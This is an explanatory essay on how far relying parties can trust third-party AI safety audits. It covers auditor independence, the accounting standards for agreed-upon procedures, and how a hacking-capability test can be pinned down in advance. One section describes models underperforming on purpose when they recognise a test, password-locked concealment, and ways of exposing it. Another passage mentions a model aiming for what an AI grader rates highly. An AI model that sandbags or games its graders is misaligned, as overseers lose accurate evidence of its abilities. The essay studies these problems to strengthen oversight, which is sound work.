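# Relying on third-party AI safety audits when the auditor's independence cannot be verified

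## What is a third-party AI safety audit, and why can the auditor's independence not be checked?

A third-party AI safety audit is an assessment of an AI model, or of the safeguards around it, by a body outside the company that built the model (the developer). The auditor may be a commercial firm, a non-profit or a government institute, and an AI system may do part of the work. People in the field use the word "audit" loosely, for anything from a short round of tests before a release to an inspection of a company's security practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for something stricter, the rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to information the developer does not publish. Some evaluators have avoided the word. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced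 AI agents, once issued a notice, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, to explain that it had never meant to claim it had audited anything.

The term "third party" is loosely defined. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a convention in which a company auditing its own product carries out a first-party audit, a customer checking a supplier carries out a second-party audit, and an "ostensibly independent" body engaged for the purpose carries out a third-party audit. The paper adds that some people would count a consultant hired and paid by the company as a third party, while others would deny that such a consultant provides external oversight at all.

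The reason to bring in an outsider is that a developer testing its own model also wants to sell it, and its safety staff may come under pressure to sign off in time for a launch. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, accepts that outside assessments may help build confidence in safety claims and may supplement a company's own expertise. A relying party is a regulator, customer or company board that acts on the audit's result without having done the work. It hopes to get assurance, meaning a conclusion from the auditor that gives a reader more reason to believe a claim.

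### What each party can see

The developer sees nearly everything, including the model's internals, its own test results and the contract with the auditor, while the auditor sees only what the developer allows. Sometimes the auditor can only send prompts and read the replies. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asks for more access, including to versions of the model without safety filters, so that it can measure what the model could do if someone bypassed the safeguards.

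A party relying on an audit sees the report but usually not the contract behind it, which Brundage and colleagues describe as individually negotiated and strictly confidential. They note that the public sometimes does not even learn who the evaluator was. SecureBio's terms are fairly generous by comparison. It lets the developer read its reports before publication and point out confidential business information for redaction, but not remove unfavourable findings, and it tells readers whether the redactions affect its conclusions. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* explains that the international standard ISAE 3000 distinguishes the party responsible for what is examined from the party that commissions the examination, but allows one organisation to be both. In AI, the developer is usually both, so it can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

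In a hypothetical case, a developer decides to release a new model only if it solves fewer than 20 of 100 cybersecurity tasks, such as breaking into a practice server. The developer hires an auditor to run the tasks and report whether the model stays under that limit. The auditor reports that it does, the developer releases the model, and a regulator reads the report.

The regulator knows who the two parties are, how many tasks there were, that the developer chose the limit, and whatever the auditor has declared about its funding and methods. Unless the report covers them, the regulator does not know how many attempts the model had at each task, how much work went into the prompts and tools, or whether the auditor discarded some tasks as faulty after seeing the scores. The regulator also does not know whether the developer tried another auditor first. A fuller report could supply most of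 this information, but it could not show whether the auditor was hoping for a low score each time it had a choice to make. The auditor makes many such choices, and the European policy institute interface observes that tests of general-purpose models leave assessors great discretion over the exact method.

The scoring makes this worse, because an auditor who puts less effort into drawing out what a model can do will tend to get a lower count, and a lower count makes the model look safer. A low count in the report can therefore mean either that the model is harmless or that the auditor didn't try hard enough.

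### Independence in fact and in appearance

The IESBA, which writes the international ethics code for accountants, divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind, or independence in fact, is the state of mind that lets an auditor reach a conclusion unaffected by influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance is the absence of circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity or objectivity had been compromised. A conflict of interest, such as a fee or a shareholding, is a circumstance that gives the auditor a reason to prefer one result to another. An auditor can still judge fairly despite a conflict, or be biased without a visible one.

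The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) drew the same distinction when it rewrote its rules for company auditors in 2000. Its *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* describes independence as a "mental state of objectivity and lack of bias". An auditor is not independent if direct evidence shows that it is biased, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that it could not judge impartially. The SEC added the second test because mental states can generally be inferred only from external facts. It wrote that objectivity "rarely can be observed directly" and that investors' confidence therefore rests largely on perception.

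This works tolerably as a rule for accountants, but it helps the regulator less in the 100-task case. The SEC's test assumes a reasonable investor who knows all the relevant facts, but the regulator knows only a small part of them. Under the corresponding test in the IESBA's code, accountants judge whether they appear independent by imagining how an informed outsider would weigh what the accountants know or ought to know.

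The regulator cannot establish independence by asking the auditor, because an honest auditor, a dishonest one and one who was biased without knowing it would all say they were impartial. Two SEC commissioners, Lee and Crenshaw, opposed a loosening of the independence rules, writing that people and organisations are "so often inept at perceiving their own conflicts of interest". The IESBA also warns accountants about unconscious bias. Disclosure helps only with ties that somebody has recognised and declared, and even a complete list would not show whether the auditor gave way to the pressures those ties create.

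Writers on AI sometimes define independence differently. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or their computing provider. It also requires that they be able to run and repeat the tests and sustain the work over time. These conditions are easier to investigate than a state of mind because they concern who controls what, but an evaluator could meet all of them and still want a particular answer.

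### The ties between AI auditors and developers

Fees are the familiar tie between an auditor and the company it audits. Brundage and colleagues want payment never to depend on the result, but concede that this is not enough, since an auditor may still believe that the next engagement depends on a favourable finding. Evidence from other industries suggests that the source of payment does change what auditors report. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares evaluators funded by AI companies with the credit-rating agencies that took their fees from the issuers they rated, an arrangement that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. So few companies build the most advanced models that a specialist AI auditor might struggle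 to stay below such a limit. AI may need a higher limit, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, but raising it would not make the auditor any less dependent.

An auditor that refuses fees can still have conflicting incentives. SecureBio charges for-profit companies for some engagements and not for others, and its public reports disclose which. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from them. Developers bill for the use of a model by the token, a unit of text, so METR would otherwise have to buy these. In an earlier post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". For example, it was open to donations from individual laboratory employees, and several laboratories gave it free access to models even when it was not evaluating them. METR now refuses donations from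 employees of the leading AI companies but still uses the free tokens.

Dependence on future access may influence an auditor more than money does. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in finance, health care, environmental protection and other fields, and found that every one gave auditors some way to access confidential information. Outsiders who want to examine AI products have no such established way in. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes METR and two similar groups, Apollo Research and Transluce, as surviving on "whatever access they can negotiate". Such a group can feel pressure even if nobody threatens it. Adan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work about academics who depend on industry, argue that such evaluators have an implicit reason to avoid findings that might lose them their access.

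The study also examined twelve evaluation projects in Africa and found that evaluators who designed their own tests, but did not control the computing, funding and model access behind them, never had more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the definition of independence, which includes being able to continue without a provider's consent. It is evidence that these evaluators were exposed to pressure, but the study did not set out to measure whether any of them softened a finding.

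People also move between the laboratories and the auditing field. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that former OpenAI employees founded AVERI, which works on standards for AI audits and where Brundage works. People who leave a laboratory may keep shares in it, and may be unable to sell them quickly if the company is private. Barnes wrote that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at the laboratories, where pay is soaring. An auditor's employee may therefore be assessing a possible future employer.

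The usual remedy for conflicts of interest is a cooling-off period and a ban on shareholdings. But Brundage and colleagues fear that, because the pool of experts is small, excluding everyone who holds shares in an AI company could leave too few people able to do the work. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company under audit and let other team members declare theirs. The shortage also means that a regulator who distrusts one auditor's connections may have trouble finding another competent auditor without any. METR alone has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

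Shared beliefs can also compromise an auditor's independence, and they are harder to declare than financial interests. METR states that humanity could lose control of AI systems, and that events could move too fast for people to respond. An evaluator who believes this might be biased against the developer and look harder for danger than the evidence warrants. The same evaluator might instead sympathize with the developer's safety staff, many of whom have the same worries, and adopt their view of what counts as a dangerous result. The IESBA's code covers confirmation bias, groupthink, and the "familiarity threat" of growing too sympathetic to a client over a long or close relationship. A register of payments and shareholdings would miss all three. None of this is evidence that METR or anyone else has skewed a result, and METR has published its beliefs, so readers can take them into account.

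### What nobody has checked and what nobody can check

Readers cannot see many of these ties only because nobody has required the parties to disclose them. An authority that could demand documents could establish what the developer paid, what share of the auditor's income that was, who held shares and what the contract allowed. Brundage and colleagues propose public registers of auditors' affiliations and an oversight board like the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies. Progress so far is modest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the White House accord of September 2026, which calls for outside auditors, does not define what independence requires.

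A reader could learn a good deal about independence in appearance from better records, but even complete records could not prove independence in fact. An investigator might disprove it by finding a message in which the auditor admits to having gone easy on the model, but no message could prove that the auditor had not. A long history of unwelcome findings is some evidence of independence, since it suggests that the auditor is willing to displease developers. However, this is evidence about the auditor's habits, and the regulator needs to know whether the auditor was independent on these 100 tasks.

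Incompetence is a different problem from bias and is easier to test for. The IESBA's code treats objectivity and professional competence separately. In the 100-task case, an auditor who does not know how to get good work out of a model will report a low count in good faith, and a government institute with no commercial ties could make the same mistake. Giving the auditor a model whose score other testers have already established could expose this incompetence. A biased auditor might well pass the same test, because the result would not affect its interests.

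The regulator can thus learn something about the auditor's skill and ties, but has to decide about the model without knowing whether the auditor's judgement was independent. People disagree about whether the way the audit was done can make up for this. Desai, whose firm sells accredited AI assurance, considers independence indispensable because an opinion is only as credible as the people who give it and the evidence they have. Others would answer that procedure can suffice, because an auditor who must follow steps fixed in advance has little room to act on a bias. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* would replace independence with incentives by requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers have their own capital at stake when they assess the risk. Some also hope that checkable evidence can make independence unnecessary, since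 a reader who can repeat the 100 tasks, or verify cryptographically that a stated program ran on the stated model, need not care who ran them first.

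## What can a reader conclude from agreed procedures alone?

Accountants offer a service in which they agree on a list of steps with a client, carry them out, and report the results without giving an opinion on them. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020) sets the international rules for such engagements agreed since January 2022. It does not require the accountant to be independent, so it is directly relevant to the 100-task case, in which the regulator has a result but cannot establish whether the auditor was independent.

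The usual readers of these reports are regulators, lenders and grant funders. In some countries, according to the IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2018), banks ask for agreed procedures on a borrower's inventory and unpaid invoices instead of audited accounts. The IAASB also gives non-financial examples, such as passenger numbers reported to an aviation authority, the destruction of counterfeit goods and the process that generates lottery draws. A test of an AI model would fit the definition too. An AI evaluator who is not an accountant could claim to follow the standard, but only by meeting ethical and quality-control requirements at least as demanding as those for accountants.

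### How an engagement runs

The accountant must first find out what the engagement is for. They must decline the work if they know of facts indicating that the procedures are wrong for that purpose, for example that someone chose them to bias readers' decisions. The party hiring the accountant, called the engaging party, must acknowledge that the procedures suit the purpose. The two then sign a letter recording the purpose, the expected readers, and the nature, timing and extent of each procedure.

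The IAASB's example letter and reports concern an organisation that wants to know whether its purchases followed its own policies. The accountant agrees to get a list of the year's contracts for a certain product from management and identify those worth more than $25,000. For each of these, the accountant checks in the bidding records whether at least three pre-approved contractors competed, and compares the contract price with the amount paid. The list has 125 contracts, of which 37 are worth more than $25,000.

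In one version of the report, all 37 pass. In another, a $65,000 contract went ahead without bidding, and the amount paid differed from the contract in 26 cases. Management attributes the missing bids to an emergency and the 26 differences to a 1% rise in sales tax. The accountant reports these explanations as management's and does not judge whether they are adequate.

An accurate report can still leave out a lot. The list of contracts came from management, and none of the agreed steps would reveal a contract that management had left off it. The parties may also agree that differences within a set tolerance don't count as exceptions. The 26 exceptions arose because the amounts had to match exactly, and a tolerance of 2% would have removed all of them. The accountant would have had to state the tolerance in the report, so a careful reader could notice it, but someone who looked only for exceptions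 would find none.

### Wording that different people read the same way

The accountant may take the work only if they can describe the procedures and findings in terms that are "clear, not misleading, and not subject to varying interpretations". The IAASB considers verbs such as "compare", "inspect", "recalculate" and "observe" generally acceptable. It warns that "test", "evaluate" and "analyze" may be too imprecise unless the description specifies what the accountant will do. "Significant" is doubtful because people disagree about what it means, and "we certify" is doubtful because it implies an assurance the accountant is not giving. An instruction to review cost allocations and determine whether they are reasonable would probably be unacceptable, because some readers would take "review" to mean a form of assurance and "reasonable" has no agreed meaning.

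Agreed procedures are meant to make the result depend as little as possible on who does the work. The IAASB defines findings as factual results that can be objectively verified, and it expects different accountants who perform the same procedures to reach equivalent results. If any competent accountant would have found that 36 of the 37 contracts went out to bid, the reader has much less reason to care about the interests of the accountant who reported it.

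However, nobody has to repeat the work. An accountant who never opened the bidding records could write that all 37 contracts complied, and the report would look the same as an honest one. The IAASB says the value of these engagements comes partly from accountants following professional and ethical standards, and it requires them to keep records of what they did and found. Agreed procedures remove much of the accountant's discretion, but the reader still has to trust that the accountant followed them.

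American rules on wording are similar. The PCAOB oversees the auditors of American public companies, and its *AT Section 201 Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements* tells accountants not to agree to "overly subjective" procedures, such as evaluating another party's competence or objectivity. A regulator therefore could not use this kind of engagement to get a second firm's report that an AI auditor had been objective. The regulator could instead have the second firm compare the auditor's fee income from the developer with a stated limit, but this concerns only independence in appearance.

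### Why the accountant need not be independent

The IESBA's ethics code requires accountants to be objective in all their work, but it contains no independence requirements for agreed-upon procedures. When the IAASB proposed the revised standard in 2018, it decided against adding any. It reasoned that the accountant reports factual results, which are unlikely to be open to bias. It also thought a requirement would be inconsistent with the ethics code and too restrictive, particularly for small practices, which may never have assessed their independence from the clients who ask for this work.

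The board found it harder to decide what accountants should disclose about their independence. In 2018 it called transparency about independence essential to the public interest, and proposed that accountants who had determined that they were not independent should say so in the report. Some commenters on the draft objected that such a statement would be useless to readers, might confuse them and would diminish "the perceived value of the findings". The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2020), a staff document explaining the final decisions, reports that the board dropped the proposal because, without independence requirements for this work, accountants have no criteria for determining whether they are independent.

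The Public Interest Oversight Board, which observes the IAASB's work, had thought it would be useful for accountants to disclose whether they were independent even when they didn't have to be. The final standard, which passed with 17 of 18 votes, instead requires accountants to state either that no independence requirements apply to the engagement or that they have complied with requirements named in the report.

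The argument about criteria is sound, but the IAASB could have supplied the criteria. Independence rules already exist for audits of financial statements, and the board allows the accountant and the client to adopt them by contract, as in one of its specimen reports. It could also have asked accountants to list their fees from the client and any shareholdings, without asking them to judge whether they were independent. Currently, an accountant with no connection to the client and one who earns most of his income from it can both report that no independence requirements apply. The IAASB's staff see this statement as an alert to readers who might otherwise presume independence. It does alert them, but it gives no information about the particular accountant.

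### Findings compared with assurance

The reader gets less in return for these looser conditions. The accountant must state in the report that the work is not an assurance engagement and therefore contains no opinion or conclusion, and that further procedures might have revealed other matters. The accountant must also state that they take no view on whether the procedures were appropriate. Readers must draw their own conclusions from the findings.

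A client who wants a conclusion needs an assurance engagement. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the general standard for these engagements, except for audits and reviews of historical accounts. For "reasonable assurance", the accountant reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion. For "limited assurance", the accountant accepts a higher risk and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement.

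The accountant has far more to decide under ISAE 3000, including the nature, timing and extent of the procedures. The accountant must plan the work with professional scepticism and respond to signs of a problem, with further procedures if necessary. The accountant must also judge whether the criteria are suitable, including whether they are relevant, complete and neutral. In the purchasing example, an accountant giving assurance would have to consider whether management's list was complete, whether there really had been an emergency, and whether one breach in 37 contracts mattered.

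An accountant who makes such judgements has many opportunities to favour the client, which helps explain why ISAE 3000 makes independence a condition for accepting the work. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the engaging party makes some of these judgements when it settles the procedures, and the reader has to make the rest.

### The American rule on independence

The corresponding American standard, AT-C 215, does require the accountant to be independent. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, revised it in December 2019. The Journal of Accountancy's *More flexibility for agreed-upon procedures* (2020) explains that the requirement is in a companion section, AT-C 105, which covers every "attestation engagement", the American term for a report on something for which another party is responsible. The accountant needs to be independent only of the party responsible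 for the subject matter, and the requirement does not apply where a law or regulation obliges the accountant to take the engagement.

The difference is largely one of classification. The AICPA treats agreed-upon procedures as a type of attestation engagement, alongside examinations and reviews, so its independence rule for attestation engagements applies. The IAASB treats them as a "related service" outside assurance. The bodies also seem to disagree somewhat about what readers want. The PCAOB, which also requires independence, explains in its standard that clients hire an accountant because the report's users "require that findings be independently derived". On that view, readers of a purely factual report still care who established the facts.

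An accountant reporting under AT-C 215 states that they are required to be independent of the responsible party. This is more useful to a reader than the international standard's wording, because an accountant with a disqualifying tie to the developer should not have taken the job. But the statement only describes a duty, and it lets a reader presume independence in appearance, but not in fact.

### The 100 tasks as a report of findings

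If the developer in the 100-task case engaged its auditor under the international standard, the auditor could not agree simply to "test whether the model has dangerous hacking abilities". Both "test" and "dangerous" are open to interpretation. The two might settle on the following procedures instead:

1. Obtain from the developer access to the model version named in the engagement letter.
2. Run the model once on each of the 100 tasks listed in an annex, using the prompt, tools and time limit given there.
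3. Count a task as solved if the practice server's log shows that the model opened the target file.
4. Compare the number of solved tasks with the limit in the developer's release policy, which permits release if the number is below 20.

The auditor would then describe each procedure in the report and give the finding beside it. Only some sentences would be acceptable there.

| Sentence | Allowed? | Reason |
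|---|---|---|
| "The model solved 14 of the 100 tasks." | Yes | It is a factual result that someone else could check by repeating the steps. |
| "This is below the limit of 20 in the developer's release policy." | Yes | It compares two stated numbers. |
| "The model solved few of the tasks." | No | People differ on what counts as few. |
| "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the model is dangerous." | No | It is a form of assurance. |
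| "The model is safe to release." | No | It is an opinion, and no agreed procedure produced it. |

The PCAOB makes the same distinction. In one of its examples, an accountant counts the street blocks that contractors paved in a year and compares the total with a published chart. The accountant may report the difference in blocks, but may not say that one figure "approximated" the other.

The regulator would learn much more from this report than from a statement that the model stayed under the limit. It would know how many attempts the model had and which prompt and tools the auditor used. If three tasks had failed to start, the auditor would have to report it. A specialist at the regulator might notice that a single attempt per task was a weak effort to bring out what the model can do (elicitation). The regulator would still not know whether the developer had tried another auditor first,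 or whether the model supplied in the first step was the one the developer meant to release. The auditor took the developer's word for that, as the accountant did for the list of contracts.

An accounting firm might well lack the skill to run these tasks. The IAASB allows it to use an outside expert, such as a chemist to measure toxins in a grain sample. The firm must then evaluate the expert's competence and objectivity, and it keeps sole responsibility for the findings. If the firm used an AI evaluator as its expert, it would therefore have to judge the evaluator's objectivity, which the regulator could not do.

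The regulator would have to believe three things to conclude that the model is safe to release because it solved only 14 of 100 tasks: that the tasks cover the harmful things the model might do, that single attempts showed its real ability, and that 20 is a sensible limit. The auditor has not vouched for any of these. The argument also holds only if an AI test can be specified as precisely as a comparison of invoices, which is far from obvious.

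### Who vouches for the procedures

When the developer is the engaging party, it acknowledges that the procedures are appropriate only for a purpose it has itself identified. If that purpose is to determine whether the model scored below the limit in the release policy, the four procedures suit it very well, and the developer could truthfully acknowledge this even if the policy were a poor guide to safety. The auditor has to state the purpose in the report and warn that the report may not be suitable for any other. The regulator has a different purpose, which is to find out whether releasing the model would endanger people.

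The IAASB also considered requiring the engaging party to acknowledge that the procedures were appropriate for the report's intended users, but decided against it because the engaging party might not be able to tell. It suggests voluntary steps instead, such as asking the engaging party to send the procedures to those users or obtain their agreement. The auditor must refuse procedures it knows to be inappropriate, but its report makes no representation about whether the agreed procedures are appropriate. The developer may therefore be the only party that has judged the procedures suitable for any purpose.

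American rules used to give readers a larger role. Under the PCAOB's standard, every intended user of the report must agree to the procedures and take responsibility for whether they are sufficient, and nobody else may use the report. The PCAOB reasons that users best understand their own needs. The AICPA had a similar rule until its 2019 revision. EY's *AICPA allows agreed-upon procedures engagements to be performed in more situations* (2019) explains that companies wanted to distribute reports to large groups whose agreement would have been impractical to obtain. Accountants now warn in the report that users must decide for themselves whether the procedures are appropriate.

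The Journal of Accountancy illustrates the change with a landlord who hires an accountant to check a schedule of maintenance costs for the tenants. Under the old rule, tenants who were to use the report had to accept the procedures in advance, but now the landlord's acknowledgement is enough. The tenants can probably judge whether the procedures were adequate, but that is much harder for a customer reading about 100 hacking tasks, or for a regulator without its own technical staff.

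The engaging party can be someone other than the developer. In one of the IAASB's specimen reports, a regulator hires the accountant to carry out procedures on a company it oversees. A regulator that hired the AI auditor this way would set the purpose and agree the procedures itself, and could decide in advance what to conclude from a score of 14. The auditor might be no more independent and would still need the developer for access to the model, but the developer would no longer choose the question the audit addresses.

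Hiring the auditor would also give the regulator control over changes to the procedures, which need not be fixed before anyone sees a result. The IAASB allows the parties to amend them as new information comes to light, if they record the new terms in writing. The AICPA allows the accountant to help develop the procedures during the engagement, if the engaging party acknowledges that they are appropriate before the accountant issues the report. Its ethics division saw no real threat to independence in this, because the accountant would not be the only one assessing the procedures. That safeguard is weak if the other party is a developer that also wants a low score.

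Suppose the model solves 23 of the 100 tasks on the first run. The developer and the auditor look at the tasks again, agree that nine of the solved ones were faulty, and amend the letter to cover the remaining 91. The auditor can then truthfully report that the model solved 14 of the 91 agreed tasks. An auditor who knew that the aim was to mislead would have to refuse the amendment, but one who was merely inclined to be helpful might find the nine tasks faulty in good faith. Under the international standard, the auditor may disclose the original procedures and the date the parties agreed to them, but does not have to. A regulator relying on such a report should ask for both.

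## How far can an AI safety test be reduced to agreed steps?

An auditor who wants a low score can lower it only where the agreed steps leave the auditor a choice. The four procedures drafted for the 100-task test already settle some of these choices, such as which prompt to use. The table lists every choice that could change the result. The parties can write a rule for each before the test, but someone still has to judge whether the rule is good.

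| Choice | What the parties can fix in advance | What still takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The list of 100 tasks | Whether they resemble the attacks people would really attempt |
| Model version | The exact version, and whether its safety filters are on | Whether later changes to the model make the result out of date |
| Elicitation | The prompt, tools, memory settings and computing budget | Whether a more skilled tester would have got more out of the model |
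| Number of attempts | The number per task, and whether one success is enough | How many tries an attacker would have |
| Scoring | The entry in the server's log that counts as a success | What to make of a near miss |
| Exclusions | A rule for tasks that crash or fail to start | Whether an unforeseen fault spoiled a task |
| Threshold | The limit of 20 | Whether 20 separates a harmless model from a dangerous one |
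| Stopping rule | The time limit per task and the number of full runs | Whether the model was still making progress when time ran out |
| Wording of the conclusion | The sentences, with blanks for the numbers | What the numbers imply for the release |

### Clear rules that still mislead

A rule can leave the auditor no choice and still produce a misleading score. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and the model always solves 10, has a 10% chance per attempt on another 40, and cannot solve the remaining 50. With one attempt at each task, it will solve 14 on average. With ten independent attempts, its chance of solving each of the 40 rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and its average score rises to about 36. An auditor could follow a single-attempt rule exactly and report a score of 14, which would understate what an attacker could achieve with ten attempts per task.

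The parties also need a rule about repeating the whole test. If a model has an even chance of scoring below the limit on any one run, an auditor who may run the test three times and report only one score has an 87.5% chance of getting a score below the limit, which is the result the developer wants.

Scoring rules borrowed from ordinary benchmarks can understate a model's danger. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests for AI, marks a task as incorrect when a model does not produce a full output, according to the notes on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. This rule is strict on a leaderboard, where developers want high scores. In a test of hacking ability, it would make the model look safer every time the software failed. The parties could agree instead to rerun such tasks and count them as solved if the output is still incomplete.

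Human testers could also settle most arguments about faulty tasks before the run. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between 2 and 10 members of the public attempted each task for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test from the same foundation, and that at least two people solved each task in the final set. If people had worked through all 100 hacking tasks beforehand, they would have found many of the broken ones and the unintended shortcuts, and the auditor would have had less excuse to discard tasks later.

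A log entry works well for scoring tasks with one definite end point. For open-ended tasks, such as writing a convincing fraudulent email, testers may use another AI model as the grader, and the model under test may be good at getting high ratings from it. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at aiming for what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not match what the user wanted.

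### How much elicitation changes a score

Elicitation is the hardest of these choices to specify well. Much of it depends on the harness (or scaffold), the software that passes information to the model, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember. The harness's effect is especially clear on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the model has to work out the rules for itself. Models are scored on how efficiently they get through the games compared with people. ARC-AGI-3 does not test for dangerous abilities, but it requires a long series of actions, as breaking into a server would.

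OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the same model, the company's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% after OpenAI turned on two settings. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's settings kept the reasoning and summarised the older material.

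ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. Its standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while its "provider adapter" uses the memory features each developer built for its own models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. The gap was wider for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% and 49.8%. The setup can also change which model comes first. Astra was the first model to reach 100%, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, with 81.2%.

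Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts, also affects scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for an earlier Astra model at six effort levels. With the standard harness, the model scored 35.2% at "none", 17.5% at "low" and 62.7% at the highest level. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a small increase in effort will always bring out more ability. With the adapter, the same model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9%.

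The result of the 100-task test would reverse if the model solved 20 tasks instead of 14. That is an increase of about 43%, much smaller than the change from OpenAI's two settings, which nearly tripled a score. OpenAI looked for a fault in the harness because the low scores puzzled it. A developer would have no such reason to investigate a low score in a hacking test.

Some evidence comes from tests closer to dangerous capabilities. Gringras and Salahshoor's *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites 2024 work by METR in which, on certain tasks for AI agents, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. The form of the questions may also matter. Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts, from results on proxies, that risk assessments that rely on multiple-choice questions will mischaracterise the real risks. It treats tests of weapons knowledge, hacking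 and deception as the most urgent place to check this prediction.

More thorough elicitation does not remove the difficulty. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes tests that gave models larger computing budgets, summaries of their earlier work and repeated chances to submit an answer. Because these tests used one simple harness, the paper calls its results a conservative lower bound on what extra computing can achieve. A successful test shows a minimum level of capability, but the developer's release rule requires evidence of a maximum. An auditor can supply that evidence only by arguing that nobody else would have got much more out of the model, and no agreed step can replace this judgement about other people's skill.

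### Models that recognise a test

Good elicitation may still fail if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that could tell a practice server from a real one might fail the tasks only on the practice server. A second auditor who repeated the agreed steps would then get the same low count of completed tasks, so their agreement would not be evidence that the count was right.

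The theoretical paper *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that testers cannot detect some kinds of concealment just by giving a model inputs and observing what it does. They may have to alter the model to expose the hidden ability. The paper discusses experiments in which researchers trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few high-quality demonstrations often restored the hidden ability. Another method is to add random noise to the model. As the noise increases, performance steadily falls if the model was using its full ability, but can unexpectedly improve if it was hiding some of it.

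In the password experiments, the researchers had installed the concealment themselves. The results show that retraining can uncover a hidden ability, but not how often commercial models hold back when they recognise a test. A model that passes these checks may still have a hidden ability, because retraining often, but not always, uncovers one.

The parties could add such a check to the agreed procedures. The auditor might repeat the 100 tasks at three stated levels of noise and report each score as a factual finding. However, the auditor would need permission to alter the model, or would have to trust the developer to do it. Unless the parties also defined in advance how large an improvement counts as suspicious, the auditor would have to decide after seeing the scores.

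### From benchmarks to safety arguments

Agreed steps work best for a fixed benchmark like the 100-task test, where the auditor mainly runs tasks and counts successes. Somebody still has to decide whether the benchmark measures the right thing. For example, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that reviewers ask whether "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden file, test real offensive ability or just puzzle-solving.

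An auditor needs more judgement to check whether a developer has complied with its safety framework, the document that sets out which dangers the developer will test for and how it will respond. Some commitments are simple to check, such as running a certain test before release, but others are much vaguer. One framework commits its developer to "concerted efforts at capability elicitation", with resources that should reflect those available to the people who might misuse the model. To establish a breach, an auditor would have to decide how much effort counts as concerted and what resources a criminal group would have.

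*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the written frameworks, and gave this one 75% for justifying its elicitation methods. The framework earned credit for naming techniques and linking the effort to attackers' resources, but lost marks for not stating what resources it assumed attackers would have. The percentage depends on the graders' opinion of how much detail is enough.

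The most demanding kind of audit examines the developer's whole argument that a system is safe, known as a safety case. The Forum describes how reviewers trace the reasoning from the test results to a claim such as "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". They look for unstated assumptions, circular arguments, selective use of data, and arguments that treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. A developer might easily make that last mistake if its model had solved only 14 of 100 tasks.

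The Forum accepts that the results of such reviews vary with the reviewer's expertise and approach. An auditor could agree to list each of the developer's claims beside the evidence cited for it, and two competent auditors might well produce the same list. But whether the evidence supports the claims is a matter of opinion. A regulator deciding about a release most needs an answer to that question, and agreed procedures give the least protection against bias in answering it.

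### Registering the test in advance

Scientists who pre-register a study file their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis in a dated registry before they collect data, so readers can compare the plan with the published results. An auditor could file the rules in the middle column of the table in the same way. If the parties then discarded nine tasks after a first run, readers would see that the plan had been to count all 100. If every auditor had to register, a developer that tried three auditors and published one report would leave two plans in the registry with no matching report.

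The developer usually has the model before the auditor does, so it can run similar tasks privately. If it learns, for example, that the model solves about 14 in 100, it can register a limit of 20 with little risk of exceeding it. To prevent this, the parties would have to register the plan before the developer ran its own tests, and perhaps before it finished training the model. But a developer that knows the tasks that early can train the model to refuse or fail them while leaving it just as capable of similar attacks.

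Keeping the tasks secret solves part of this problem. ARC Prize reports leading scores only on tasks it keeps wholly or partly private, which reduces the risk that a model has already seen them in training. An auditor could register the method, the limit and the number of tasks, and withhold the tasks until after the test. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. But secrecy makes the result harder to check, because outsiders cannot repeat tasks they have not seen. And if the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to record the tasks as the auditor sends them.

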